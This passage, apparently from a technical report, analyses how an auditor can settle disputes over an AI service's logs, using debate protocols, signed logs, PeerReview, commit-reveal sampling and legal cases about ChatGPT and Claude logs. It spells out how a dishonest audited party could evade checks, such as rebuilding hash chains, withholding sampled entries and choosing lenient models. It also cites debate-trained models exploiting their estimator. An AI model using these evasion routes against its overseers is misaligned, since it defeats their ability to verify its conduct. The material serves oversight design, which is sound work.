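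This leaves open whether there are other equilibria. A cruder scheme than theirs shows why that matters. The arbitrator accepts whatever number of violations both parties report, and fines both if their numbers differ. If both report 40, neither gains by changing its report, but the same is true if both report zero or 17. If the developer publicly commits to reporting zero, the regulator must either agree or pay a fine.

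A truth source removes these false equilibria. Suppose that when the numbers differ, the auditor checks an entry chosen by the party that reports more violations, and whoever is wrong pays the other. If both parties planned to report zero, the regulator could gain by reporting 40 instead and pointing the auditor to a real violation. This again requires that the regulator know where a violation is and keep what it wins.

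### Debate when nobody can find the flaw

A party may know that its opponent's argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. The developer that kept only a tally was in this position when it faced a padded list of 31. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. A quick test can show that a large number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

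In this protocol, a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one. The prover profits only by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. If neither the prover nor the estimator can locate the one false entry on the list of 31, the estimator gives each entry a 1 in 31 chance of being false, and the prover can't reliably win a bet against that.

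The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds for any argument, but an honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. In their example, two thirds of studies find a drug effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

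ρ varies widely between claims about logs. If the prover splits "no banned answer occurred" into one subclaim per request, ρ is 1,000,000, because a single wrong subclaim makes the conclusion false. For "the rate is below 1%", with 40 real violations, ρ is about 100, because another 9,960 subclaims would have to be wrong. In practice, the prover would split a claim into a few parts at a time, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks quickly as ρ grows. After *d* rounds of splitting, it is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), which is less than one in a thousand for ρ = 4 and *d* = 4.

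Beth Barnes, whose earlier work described the problem of hidden flaws, raised a similar objection to the 2025 version of the protocol in comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She pointed out that the protocol's stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. In the same discussion, Irving explained that the estimator has to know whatever the prover knows. This is plausible if both are copies of one AI model, but a regulator doesn't know everything a developer knows.

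Some evidence also suggests that AI models don't learn to play this game well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a language model with about one billion weights to debate questions about long texts. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it, but results from such a small model are weak evidence for the claim about scale. Before training, the estimator also sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the scoring treated these failures as perfect predictions.

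### Correlated evidence

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe one way to make an argument stable: support each subclaim with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the evidence is wrong falls exponentially as the prover adds more. They say it is an open problem whether a human judge can tell if pieces of evidence are independent.

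The online post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* works out what happens when errors in the evidence aren't independent. Its author doesn't work on debate protocols and says that nobody who does had checked the argument. Suppose all the evidence depends on one hidden assumption, which is false with probability *p*. Each piece is then wrong with probability *p*, as it would be with independent errors, so checking pieces one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But when one piece is wrong, all of them are, so the majority vote fails with probability *p* no matter how much evidence the prover adds.

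Weaker links matter too. If any two errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* votes are worth only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, at least for estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.01, even a billion votes are worth no more than 100. The post also uses Cantelli's inequality to limit how often a very large majority vote can fail:

P(failure) ≤ *V*/(*V* + (½ − *p*)²), where *V* = *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

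Suppose the auditor asks many experts about one sealed copy, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.01, the panel could be wrong up to 1.7% of the time. At a correlation of 0.1, it could be wrong up to 15% of the time.

The post isn't quite right to treat its hidden assumption as the worst case. When all the votes fail together, *r* is 1 and the limit is 4*p*(1 − *p*), nearly four times the actual failure rate when *p* is small. At low correlations, the worst case is a milder blind spot that makes each vote wrong slightly more than half the time. This fits Aksu's theorem that a shared cause of error sets a lower limit on a majority's failure rate only if it can make the voters worse than chance. For example, if badly scanned copies raise each expert's error rate from 10%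 to 40%, a large panel still gets the right answer, but if they raise it to 60%, the panel almost always gets those copies wrong.

There seems to be no direct reply to the post, but the July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is relevant. They report that the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of its definition of stability. The definition given above is the corrected one, and it allows errors to be correlated in any way. With this definition, a majority vote over evidence that all points to the same conclusion has a ρ of about 2. If each piece of evidence has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most about a 2% chance, even if the same flaw affects all the pieces. A prover who relies on this limit doesn't need independent evidence, but can't push the error towards zero by adding more evidence.

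The guarantee against dishonest provers never depended on stability, although the post also describes correlated evidence as a tool for a dishonest prover. The guarantee does depend on the person who judges the last subclaim. In the discussion of the 2025 summary, a reader asked what happens if people share a systematic bias, and Irving replied that such a bias can make the outcome unsafe even if the debaters could examine every branch of the argument. Likewise, an expert who doesn't recognise one kind of banned answer will miss it in every sealed copy, whichever party chooses the copies.

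## When only the parties' own logs exist

Suppose nobody kept the sealed copies that let the auditor check what the service had answered. The auditor has only the two logs, and for request 417,203 the developer's log contains a harmless answer while the regulator's contains a banned one.

### Two histories that leave the same logs

As in Robie and Yoon's example, the auditor now has a sender's log containing a message *M* with a valid signature, and a receiver's log containing a different message *M*′ with an invalid signature. Two histories would explain these logs. The receiver may have invented *M*′ to avoid responsibility for *M*, or the sender may have sent *M*′ with a deliberately invalid signature so that it could deny the message later, and logged *M* instead.

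Whatever rule the auditor uses, its only input is this pair of logs. Let *q* be the probability that the rule blames the receiver. If the receiver lied, the verdict is right with probability *q*. If the sender lied, it is right with probability at most 1 − *q*, because the auditor can't blame both. Therefore

P(right if the receiver lied) + P(right if the sender lied) ≤ 1

An auditor who always sides with the sender reaches the correct verdict every time in the first history and never in the second. An auditor who tosses a coin is correct with probability one half in each history. One who always answers "not decided" is never correct in either, but never condemns an honest party.

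This argument doesn't depend on the number of entries, so reading all 1,000,000 entries in both logs doesn't help. Questioning the parties doesn't help either, as long as the liar can give the answers an honest party would have given in the other history. The developer's chance of winning is the same whether its claim is true or false, so in the terms used for competing provers, *c* can't be larger than *s*.

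An auditor who knows how often each side lies can rule correctly more often. If the developer is the one lying in nine out of ten such disputes, an auditor who always sides with the regulator will be correct in 90% of them, but will rule against every honest developer.

To do better, the auditor needs evidence that a lying party could not have. The parties usually have to create this evidence when the event happens.

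### Refusing messages without a valid signature

The tie arises because an honest receiver may accept and log a message with an invalid signature. If the rules require receivers to discard such messages, an honest receiver never logs one, so any such entry counts against the receiver. The sender also gains nothing by sending an invalid signature, because the message has no effect.

In the running example, the developer could sign each answer together with its request number, and the gateway could block any answer without a valid signature. The regulator would then hold 40 banned answers signed by the developer and couldn't fabricate more. The signed answers would replace the sealed copies as a truth source, but only for traffic that passed through the gateway.

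The gateway must really block unsigned answers, even when a customer is waiting. If it forwards and logs them, those entries prove nothing.

The type of signature matters too. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that decides what an AI agent may do for its user. The user and the gateway share a secret key and use it to compute a tag for each message, which is faster than using public-key signatures. But the gateway could have made any of these tags itself, so they don't prove anything to an outside judge who distrusts the gateway's operator. A public-key signature avoids this problem because only the user holds the signing key.

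### Receipts and the problem of who signs last

A signature can prove that the developer sent an answer, but not that the gateway received it. To prove delivery, the developer needs a receipt signed by the regulator. If the regulator reads the message before signing, it can then refuse to sign. If it has to sign first, the developer can keep the receipt and send nothing.

Robie and Yoon review several remedies. In some protocols, the parties exchange the message and the proof bit by bit, so that neither is usable until both are complete. In others, an arbitrator steps in only if someone cheats, but both parties must trust the arbitrator. Some designs therefore include a way to hold a dishonest arbitrator to account.

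Receipts for AI agents raise the simpler question of whose key signs them. *Notarized Agents* (2026) surveys several projects that issue them. In one, Agent Receipts, the platform that runs the agent signs, so the agent's operator controls the key. In a dispute with the operator, such a receipt is only a signed version of the operator's own log. One project added a second signature by the server that responds to the agent, which gives the auditor evidence from the other side of the exchange.

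### How PeerReview works

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, combine signatures, receipts and witnesses in a system for networks whose members don't trust each other. Each computer, or node, logs every message it sends or receives. The log is a hash chain, which means that the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *H*(*c*ₖ))

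Here *H* is the hash function, *s*ₖ is the number of entry *k*, *t*ₖ is its type and *c*ₖ is its content. Changing an early entry changes every later hash. A node that signs its latest entry number and hash therefore commits to its whole log up to that entry. The system uses these signed positions as follows:

1. Before node A sends a message to node B, it logs the message and attaches its signed position.
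2. B discards the message if the signature is invalid. Otherwise, it logs the message along with A's signed position and returns a receipt with its own signed position.
3. If no receipt arrives, A alerts B's witnesses, a group of nodes with the job of monitoring B. They forward the message to B and treat B as suspect until it responds.
4. Nodes that receive signed positions from B pass them on to B's witnesses. The witnesses ask B for all entries between the earliest and latest positions and check that every position belongs to one chain.
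5. The witnesses replay B's log. They run a reference copy of B's software on the inputs in the log and compare its outputs with those that B recorded.
6. Other nodes fetch the evidence from the witnesses and check it for themselves.

The second step resolves the tie in Robie and Yoon's example. B can't log an invented message from A, because the entry must include a matching position signed by A. B also can't be left with a badly signed message, because it discards those.

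The third step reduces the problem of who signs last. If B withholds a receipt, honest nodes can refuse to deal with B until it acknowledges the message. But B can clear itself by accepting the message late, since its earlier silence may have been a network fault. So this procedure may not settle a dispute between the developer and the regulator over whether a warning arrived before a deadline.

The fourth step catches a node that keeps two logs. In a toy protocol from Haeberlen and colleagues, each server has ten units of storage to lend. Suppose a server lends eight units to one client and five to another at the same time. Each client sees a normal exchange, and the server could show each one a log that omits the other's loan. Once the witnesses have the signed positions from both clients, the server can't produce one chain that contains them all and obeys the rules.

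### What PeerReview guarantees

PeerReview has two main guarantees:

- Completeness: if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest node, every honest node eventually exposes or permanently suspects a faulty node involved. This may be an accomplice that passed on the effects. A node that never acknowledges an honest node's message also ends up under permanent suspicion.
- Accuracy: no honest node ever exposes another honest node or suspects it forever. An honest node can clear itself by producing its log and answering the challenges against it.

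These guarantees require deterministic software, which always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Messages between honest nodes must also eventually arrive, and each misbehaving node must have at least one honest witness.

Guaranteeing each node an honest witness when up to 10% of 1,000 nodes may be faulty requires 100 witnesses per node. If a 1% chance that some node has only faulty witnesses is acceptable, the paper's formula gives five witnesses per node, or seven in a network of 100,000 nodes. The full guarantee also makes the number of messages grow with the square of the number of nodes, which limits it to networks of a few hundred nodes.

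In a dispute between two parties, each could act as a witness by forwarding any signed position that contradicts the other's log. Anyone can check such a contradiction, so the auditor wouldn't have to know in advance which party is honest. But if the two colluded, neither would forward the evidence.

Replay can't verify information that comes from outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. In their expanded technical report, a node's behaviour is valid if its software could have produced its outputs from its recorded inputs. A false wind reading would therefore pass if the software handled it properly.

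Replay is also difficult for AI services, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) therefore defines non-repudiation for AI agents without requiring replay. The log must contain an entry for every action of specified types, such as tool calls and messages. Each entry must fix which agent acted, its inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence, so that nobody can later deny or alter these details undetected. The proof covers what the system logged at the time and doesn't show whether the agent would do the same again.

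### Trusting someone to record the traffic

PeerReview needs both ends of an exchange to keep logs and sign messages. An alternative is to put one trusted recorder between them. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2017) covers the case of a company that runs an application on a cloud provider's servers and wants to know whether the provider runs it faithfully. A collector, such as a device at the edge of the company's network, records every request and response. The provider also submits reports, which the auditor doesn't trust, on what happened inside its servers.

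The auditor must accept if the provider ran the program properly, and reject if no proper run could have produced the recorded responses. Rerunning every request would take too much work, so the provider reports which requests took the same path through the program. The auditor runs these together and performs each shared step only once. In tests on a wiki, a discussion forum and a conference review site, this was 5.6 to 10.9 times as fast as rerunning everything, and added about 10% to the server's work.

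The provider's reports also list what the program read from and wrote to its database. Tan and colleagues' auditor works out each value read from earlier writes, and checks those writes by rerunning the requests that supposedly made them. They warn that if the auditor fed the reported values straight into the rerun, a dishonest provider could invent values that lead to exactly the false response it gave, and the auditor would confirm that response.

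All this depends on the collector being accurate. In the running example, the gateway sits where a collector would, but it belongs to the regulator, so trusting it means accepting the regulator's log. The parties would need to have a neutral firm run the collector, or agree before the quarter began to treat the gateway's recording as accurate. A tap on the network cables of an AI data centre raises the same question of whether both parties can trust the recording.

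Even with an accurate collector, the provider still has some freedom. It can add events that look genuine if it can get accomplices to send fake requests. Tan and colleagues assume that it can't, but admit that this assumption is less certain for a public website. The provider can also choose the order in which it handles simultaneous requests. If the application runs a lottery, the provider could hold back several requests, draw the random number, and then decide which request wins.

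### When the witness may lie

If the parties can't agree on a trusted recorder, they may have to use a witness who could be on either side. CLARINET, Robie and Yoon's system, helps participants learn over time which witnesses deserve trust.

The sender signs each message and gives it to a witness, who also signs it and forwards it to the receiver. If the message arrives with a valid signature from the witness but an invalid one from the sender, the receiver can't tell whether the sender signed badly or the witness damaged the signature, so it gives each a weak penalty. It then sends the sender a hash of what it received, along with the witness's signature. If the hash doesn't match what the sender sent, the sender knows the witness changed the message, because nobody else handled it in between and only the witness could have signed the changed version. The sender then gives the witness a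 strong penalty.

Participants can also ask each other for a signed hash of any past message. If the hash doesn't match, a participant who dealt directly with the signer gives the signer a strong penalty, while one who dealt with the signer only through an intermediary gives both of them a weak penalty.

Robie and Yoon prove that, for any message, no honest participant receives a harsher penalty than a dishonest one, and that the dishonest receive more in total. In their simulations, a weak penalty counts as one point and a strong one as three. With those weights, their analysis of a single liar among the three participants gives the following totals:

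| Who lies | Points against the liar | Points against honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | 4 | 1 against the witness |
| Receiver | 4 | 1 against the witness |
| Witness | 4 to 6 | 1 each against the sender and receiver |

The simulations covered networks of 100 to 10,000 participants, of whom 10% to 90% were dishonest. The dishonest ones behaved well for a while, then cheated in 10% to 90% of the cases where they could. On average, honest participants kept noticeably better reputations, even when 90% of the network was dishonest. Network size made little difference, but the gap in reputation shrank when dishonest participants waited longer to cheat. It was small when they behaved well for 70% of the simulation, and at 90% it almost disappeared because hardly any of them had started to cheat.

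These results depend on some favourable assumptions. Dishonest participants may share private keys and coordinate in secret, but they still deliver messages, perhaps altered, and don't try to cut honest participants off from each other. The simulated traffic was random, and the analysis doesn't cover someone who claims to have exchanged a message that nobody sent.

CLARINET also works only against repeat offenders. If the witness and the receiver collude against an honest sender, they can both log *M*′ with an invalid signature. The three logs would be the same if the sender had sent *M*′ with an invalid signature and the other two were honest, so the chances of a right verdict in these two cases again add up to at most one. A majority vote would condemn the honest sender. CLARINET may help the sender choose a better witness next time, but Robie and Yoon acknowledge that it leaves the sender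 no recourse in this dispute.

### What tamper evidence leaves open

Many logging products offer a weaker guarantee than these systems, showing only that nobody has changed a log since its owner wrote it. *AuditWeave*, for example, keeps its log as a hash chain. Its developer, Vimal Nakrani, tested it by tampering with logs in 2,000 trials, 500 each for editing an entry, swapping two entries, deleting one, and inserting a forged one. The library detected the change every time.

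Nakrani points out that the result follows from the design of a hash chain, so the trials show only that the software implements it correctly. The trials don't cover someone who changes an entry and recomputes all the later hashes. In the paper's speed tests, recording 100,000 events took about 39 microseconds per event. At that rate, the developer in the running example could rebuild the chain for 1,000,000 entries in under a minute, and the new chain would pass every check.

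Removing the most recent entries is even easier. According to the documentation for awdit, another logging package, a hash chain is still valid after its end is cut off, because no remaining entry refers to the missing ones.

The remedy in both cases is to give the latest hash to someone outside the log owner's control, which *AuditWeave* leaves to future work. Even then, the owner could show different logs to different people. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, propose that several independent witnesses sign each new hash after checking that the log has only grown since the last one. Users decide how many signatures they require. If enough witnesses are honest, the owner can't maintain two versions, but the witnesses don't check whether the entries are true.

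Tamper evidence also can't reveal an event that the owner never logged, even if the owner publishes a new hash every minute.

Even when a second log exposes an omission, it may not show who is responsible. In Zhao's case, the fourth email is missing from the agent's signed log. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email, since the gateway identifies only an account that people and the agent share. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable".

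In *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, an internet draft on records of AI systems' decisions, Kamimura (2026) recognises that an unaltered log can still be incomplete. The draft proposes to close this gap with hash trees, sequence numbers and regular publication of the trees' roots. Hash trees can prove that an entry is in the log and that a later version of the log only adds to an earlier one. Sequence numbers can reliably expose a missing entry only if someone other than the log's owner assigns them, or if the system assigns them before the owner knows what the entry will contain. The draft's stated goal of proving that no records are missing therefore requires more than these tools.

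The draft has no official standing. Anyone can submit a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, and no group there has adopted this one. Kamimura's first version dates from January 2026 and expired on 12 July. The current version appeared on 21 July and expires on 22 January 2027. Its stated purpose is to start a discussion about whether the field needs a common framework, and it doesn't define a protocol.

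## Fixing the records and drawing the sample

A commitment protects the auditor only if both parties make it before anyone knows which entries the auditor will open, because a hash that the developer publishes after the draw is just as valid as one published before it.

### The order of the steps

An audit by sampling has five steps:

1. The parties agree on the sampling frame.
2. Both parties commit to their records.
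3. Someone draws the random numbers that select the entries.
4. The parties produce those entries, and the auditor checks them against the truth source.
5. The auditor counts any entry that a party can't produce as an error.

If the parties put off the first step, each can argue for a frame that suits it. Suppose all 40 banned answers went to one customer on a trial contract. The developer could announce after the quarter that trial customers never counted as part of "the service", which would remove all 40 from the frame without falsifying an entry. The regulator could ask to include a test system on which its own staff had tried to provoke banned answers.

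Suppose the auditor draws 72,000 entries, enough for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40, and the developer sees the list before it commits. About three of the 40 will be on the list. The developer marks those three, leaves the other 37 unmarked and passes all 72,000 checks. It can no longer claim that no banned answer occurred, but it can cite the checks as support for its claim of "at most 30".

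The parties also have to commit to their records before they see each other's. If the gateway had caught only 25 of the 40 banned answers, a developer that saw the regulator's log first could mark the same 25 and hide the other 15. The two records would then match, and both would show a total below 30.

If the auditor computes the random numbers from the hash of the developer's log, the developer can manipulate the sample. Altering a meaningless detail, such as a space in a comment field, produces a new hash and therefore a new sample. If one sample in 20 misses every false entry, the developer needs about 20 attempts on average to find one that does.

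The last step matters because a developer that has published only the root of its hash tree must supply each selected entry itself. If the auditor draws a replacement whenever the developer reports an entry as unreadable, the developer can withhold every entry that would incriminate it. In the audit of 72,000 entries, falsely reporting about three entries as unreadable would reduce the chance of catching the developer from 95% to zero.

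Honest parties lose entries too. If a fault destroys one entry in 1,000, a sample of 300 includes at least one lost entry 26% of the time. The parties could agree to allow some lost entries, but allowing even three would let the dishonest developer escape about two thirds of the time.

### Random numbers that neither party controls

Each party can protect itself if the parties draw the numbers together. A party that suspects the auditor of favouring its opponent would have no reason to accept the result if the auditor drew them alone.

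Holland and colleagues describe how doubly-efficient debate does this. One debater states the probability that the next bit of a computation is 1. Each debater then asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers modulo 1, dropping the whole-number part of the sum. If the result is no larger than the stated probability, the next bit is 1. The debater has to state the probability first, because if it already knew the random number, it could choose the bit by setting the probability just above or below that number.

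Suppose the developer picks 0.70 and the regulator picks 0.55. The sum is 1.25, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.25, which selects entry 250,000 out of 1,000,000. If the regulator picks its number at random, every entry is equally likely to be selected whatever number the developer has chosen, because adding a fixed number shifts all the possible results by the same amount, with those that pass 1 wrapping around to 0. The same holds if the roles are reversed, so the draw is fair as long as one party honestly picks at random.

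This fails if either party sees the other's number first. A developer that wants entry 900,000 and hears "0.55" replies "0.35". Two AI models can consult copies of each other, but a developer and a regulator can't, so they use commitments instead:

1. Each party picks a number at random and publishes a hash of it, together with the party's name and a long random string.
2. Once both hashes are public, each party reveals its number and string.
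3. The auditor recomputes the hashes and adds the numbers.

The random string is needed because a six-digit number has only a million possible values, and the other party could hash them all in seconds to find the match. The name stops a party from copying its opponent's hash. Without it, the developer could publish the regulator's hash as its own, wait for the regulator to reveal its number and then reveal the same one. The sum of two equal whole numbers is always even, so the draw would select only even-numbered entries, and the developer could keep its false entries at odd numbers.

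To select many entries, the parties can use the sum as the starting value of a public program that lists the entries selected. The numbers should then be much longer than six digits, so that the developer can't work out every possible sample in advance.

### When a party refuses to reveal its number

The party that reveals second still has an advantage, because it learns the result before deciding whether to reveal. If the sample includes one of its false entries, it can claim to have lost its random string. Suppose the developer reveals second and has a 5% chance of passing each draw. If the auditor draws again after one refusal, the developer's overall chance of passing rises to 9.75%, and with 14 draws it exceeds 50%.

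Replacing the missing number with zero doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can still choose between the sample drawn with its number and the one drawn without it.

The simplest remedy is to treat a refusal as losing the dispute. Everyone can see who refused, so the auditor won't blame the wrong party, though a party that really lost its string will be penalized too. Alternatively, the auditor can commit to a third number and reveal it last, so that a party deciding whether to refuse doesn't know the result unless the auditor has secretly told it. The parties could also agree in advance to use the results of a public lottery held after they have committed to their records.

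### Samples chosen by the audited party

In many audits, the audited party picks the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies how much that party can gain by doing so. In the study, a firm gives an auditor part of its data, and the auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio, which is the less favoured group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the more favoured group's. Rules often require a ratio of at least 0.8. A supervisory authority with access to the full data can later test whether the sample was representative.

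A party that chooses which records to submit can mislead an auditor without forging any. Suppose a lender approved 250 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women, so the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.4. If it submits genuine files for 50 men, 25 of them approved, and 50 women, 20 of them approved, the ratio in the sample is 0.8.

Lafargue and colleagues looked for samples that improve the ratio while distorting the data as little as possible. Some of their methods made the sample more likely to include favourable cases from the disadvantaged group, or swapped people for similar people already in the data. Others altered people's attributes. The team then compared the sample with the full data using seven statistical tests, each at the 95% confidence level. The table shows the best ratio they achieved without failing any test when the firm submitted 10% or 20% of its records.

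| Data | Ratio in the full data | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Adult census | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

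The firm could reach 0.8 undetected in three of the seven datasets. Two of these, income and travel time, were already fairly close to the limit. In the third, the fraud data, only about 1% of cases are positive, so a few changes were enough. Larger samples left less room for manipulation, because random samples vary less as they grow and a distorted one stands out more.

The tests also complemented each other, since some methods passed tests that measure how much people's attributes have changed but failed tests that look for people who don't exist in the original data. For these results, Lafargue and colleagues assume that the firm knows which tests the authority will use, which they consider reasonable.

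An authority with the full data needed to run these tests could also calculate the ratio directly or draw its own sample, so the tests are most useful for proving that a firm submitted a misleading sample. To prevent misleading samples, Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the firm choose the sample freely, and to require large samples when they can't get the full data.

### Choosing a model to suit the case

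A party can also influence the result without changing the sample, by choosing the model that judges it. Suppose the parties agree that an automatic filter will decide whether the answer to request 417,203 was banned, and the developer supplies the filter. Many filters are about equally accurate overall but classify individual answers differently, so the developer can keep training new ones until it finds one that permits this answer.

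Chou, Huynh and colleagues call this soft manipulation in *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026). They trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four public datasets and kept those with a prediction error within 1% of the error of a model chosen in good faith. For each person in the test data, they checked whether any of these models reversed the decision.

| Data | People whose decision some model reversed | After adding further accuracy and fairness checks |
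|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Criminal defendants | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult census | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

No single model reversed all these decisions, so the figures describe a party that wants to win one particular case.

In hard manipulation, the party edits a trained model directly. A flexible model's prediction for each person depends on a sum of many adjustable numbers. With enough of these numbers, the party can change one person's sum without changing anyone else's. Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for all but one of the people they considered, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

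An auditor who can only send test cases to the model won't notice either kind of manipulation. An auditor with the training data and code can expose hard manipulation by rerunning the code, which produces the unedited model. Rerunning the code doesn't expose soft manipulation, because the chosen model does come from the disclosed code. To expose that, the auditor needs a plan, registered in advance, for which models the party will try and how it will choose among them.

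The same methods can change a total. Chou and colleagues estimated what share of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. Their reference model gave 32%, but other models of nearly equal accuracy gave estimates from −11% to 48%. When the models also had to pass the further checks, the range was 1% to 32%, so a company facing a damages claim could still have chosen a model that showed almost no effect.

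Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found no sector that requires parties to register their plans in advance. They recommend advance registration for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. For models in everyday use, they suggest keeping dated versions, so that a disputed decision can be examined using the model that made it. Both measures commit a party to its plan or model before it knows which case it will have to argue.

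### Models that change after the audit

An audit of a model can also go out of date. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that answers an auditor's test cases, passes the audit and then switches to a more profitable model. The auditor can't prove the switch if the new model gives the same answers to those test cases.

Yan and Zhang measure fairness by the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. To estimate it to within ε, an auditor needs a number of random test cases proportional to 1/ε². But suppose one group has 800 possible cases, the auditor tests 400 of them, and the model is flexible enough to give any combination of answers. After the audit, the company can change the model's answers to the other 400 and shift that group's rate by up to 50 percentage points, so the estimate may no longer be accurate.

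They call an estimate manipulation-proof if it is within ε of the fairness measure's value for every model the company could switch to without contradicting its recorded answers. Their method tracks every model that fits the answers so far, and picks each test case to minimise the number of further questions needed in the worst case. It stops when the measure's highest and lowest possible values are at most 2ε apart, then reports the midpoint.

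For example, suppose a lender approves everyone with an income above a cut-off, and there are 128 possible cut-offs. The auditor can find the cut-off in seven questions by halving the range each time. The lender then can't change any decision without contradicting one of its answers.

Finding the best questions can take too much computation to be practical, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster randomised method that needs almost as few questions. Both methods require the auditor to know what type of model the company uses, and neither helps much if that type can fit any set of answers. In that case, the auditor needs a commitment to the model itself. The 1,000,000 requests in the running example don't have this problem, because they have already happened and the developer can't answer them differently now.

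### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

Courts have had to settle similar questions about sampling frames. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train ChatGPT without permission. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the news organisations asked in July 2025 for a sample of 120 million chat logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed.

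Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that OpenAI had tens of billions of logs and argued that 20 million were "surely more than enough". The plaintiffs agreed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million for keywords and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works, arguing that the others were irrelevant and private.

This would have changed the sampling frame after the parties had agreed on the sample. If a search found 2,000 chats that reproduced news articles, the plaintiffs could not have confirmed that these came from 20 million chats rather than 20,000. They would also have missed any chat that paraphrased an article without using any of the keywords.

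Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal in November. As Lee explains, Wang held that the other chats were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original works. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He found that the limited sample, the removal of personal details and an existing confidentiality order gave users enough protection.

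In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse it of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026), a company spokesperson called the allegations false and said OpenAI was defending its users' privacy.

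If OpenAI did delete relevant logs, even a random sample of the remaining ones can't show what the deleted logs contained. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the penalties could include barring OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million. Like the rule that counts a missing entry as an error, this would stop a party from benefiting from its own failure to keep evidence. OpenAI opposed the request for sanctions on 14 August. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were waiting at the start of November for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

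### Prompts and outputs in Concord v. Anthropic

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing their copyright in song lyrics, including through the answers of its chatbot, Claude. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of prompts and outputs. The sample had to include records from before and after the lawsuit began and pair each output with its prompt. She also barred Anthropic from later claiming that the sample didn't represent the full six months of data. Without that rule, Anthropic could have looked at the results before deciding whether to dispute the method.

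The parties then disagreed about the size, as Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) records. For the calculation, both sides used a confidence level of 95% and assumed that 0.006% of records were relevant. With a relevant share *p* and a relative margin of error *r*, the standard formula is

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*²)

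The sides differed only on *r*. The last column of the table is the author's calculation.

| | Relative margin of error | Records | Relevant records expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 25% | 1 million | 60, give or take 15 |
| The court's order | 11.3% | 5 million | 300, give or take 34 |
| The publishers' proposal | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470, give or take about 75 |

The publishers argued that a single assumed rate hid large differences between types of prompt. They also argued that a small sample would miss rare but important events, such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to search for their lyrics. But random sampling is a poor way to find a single event, and a targeted search would be better.

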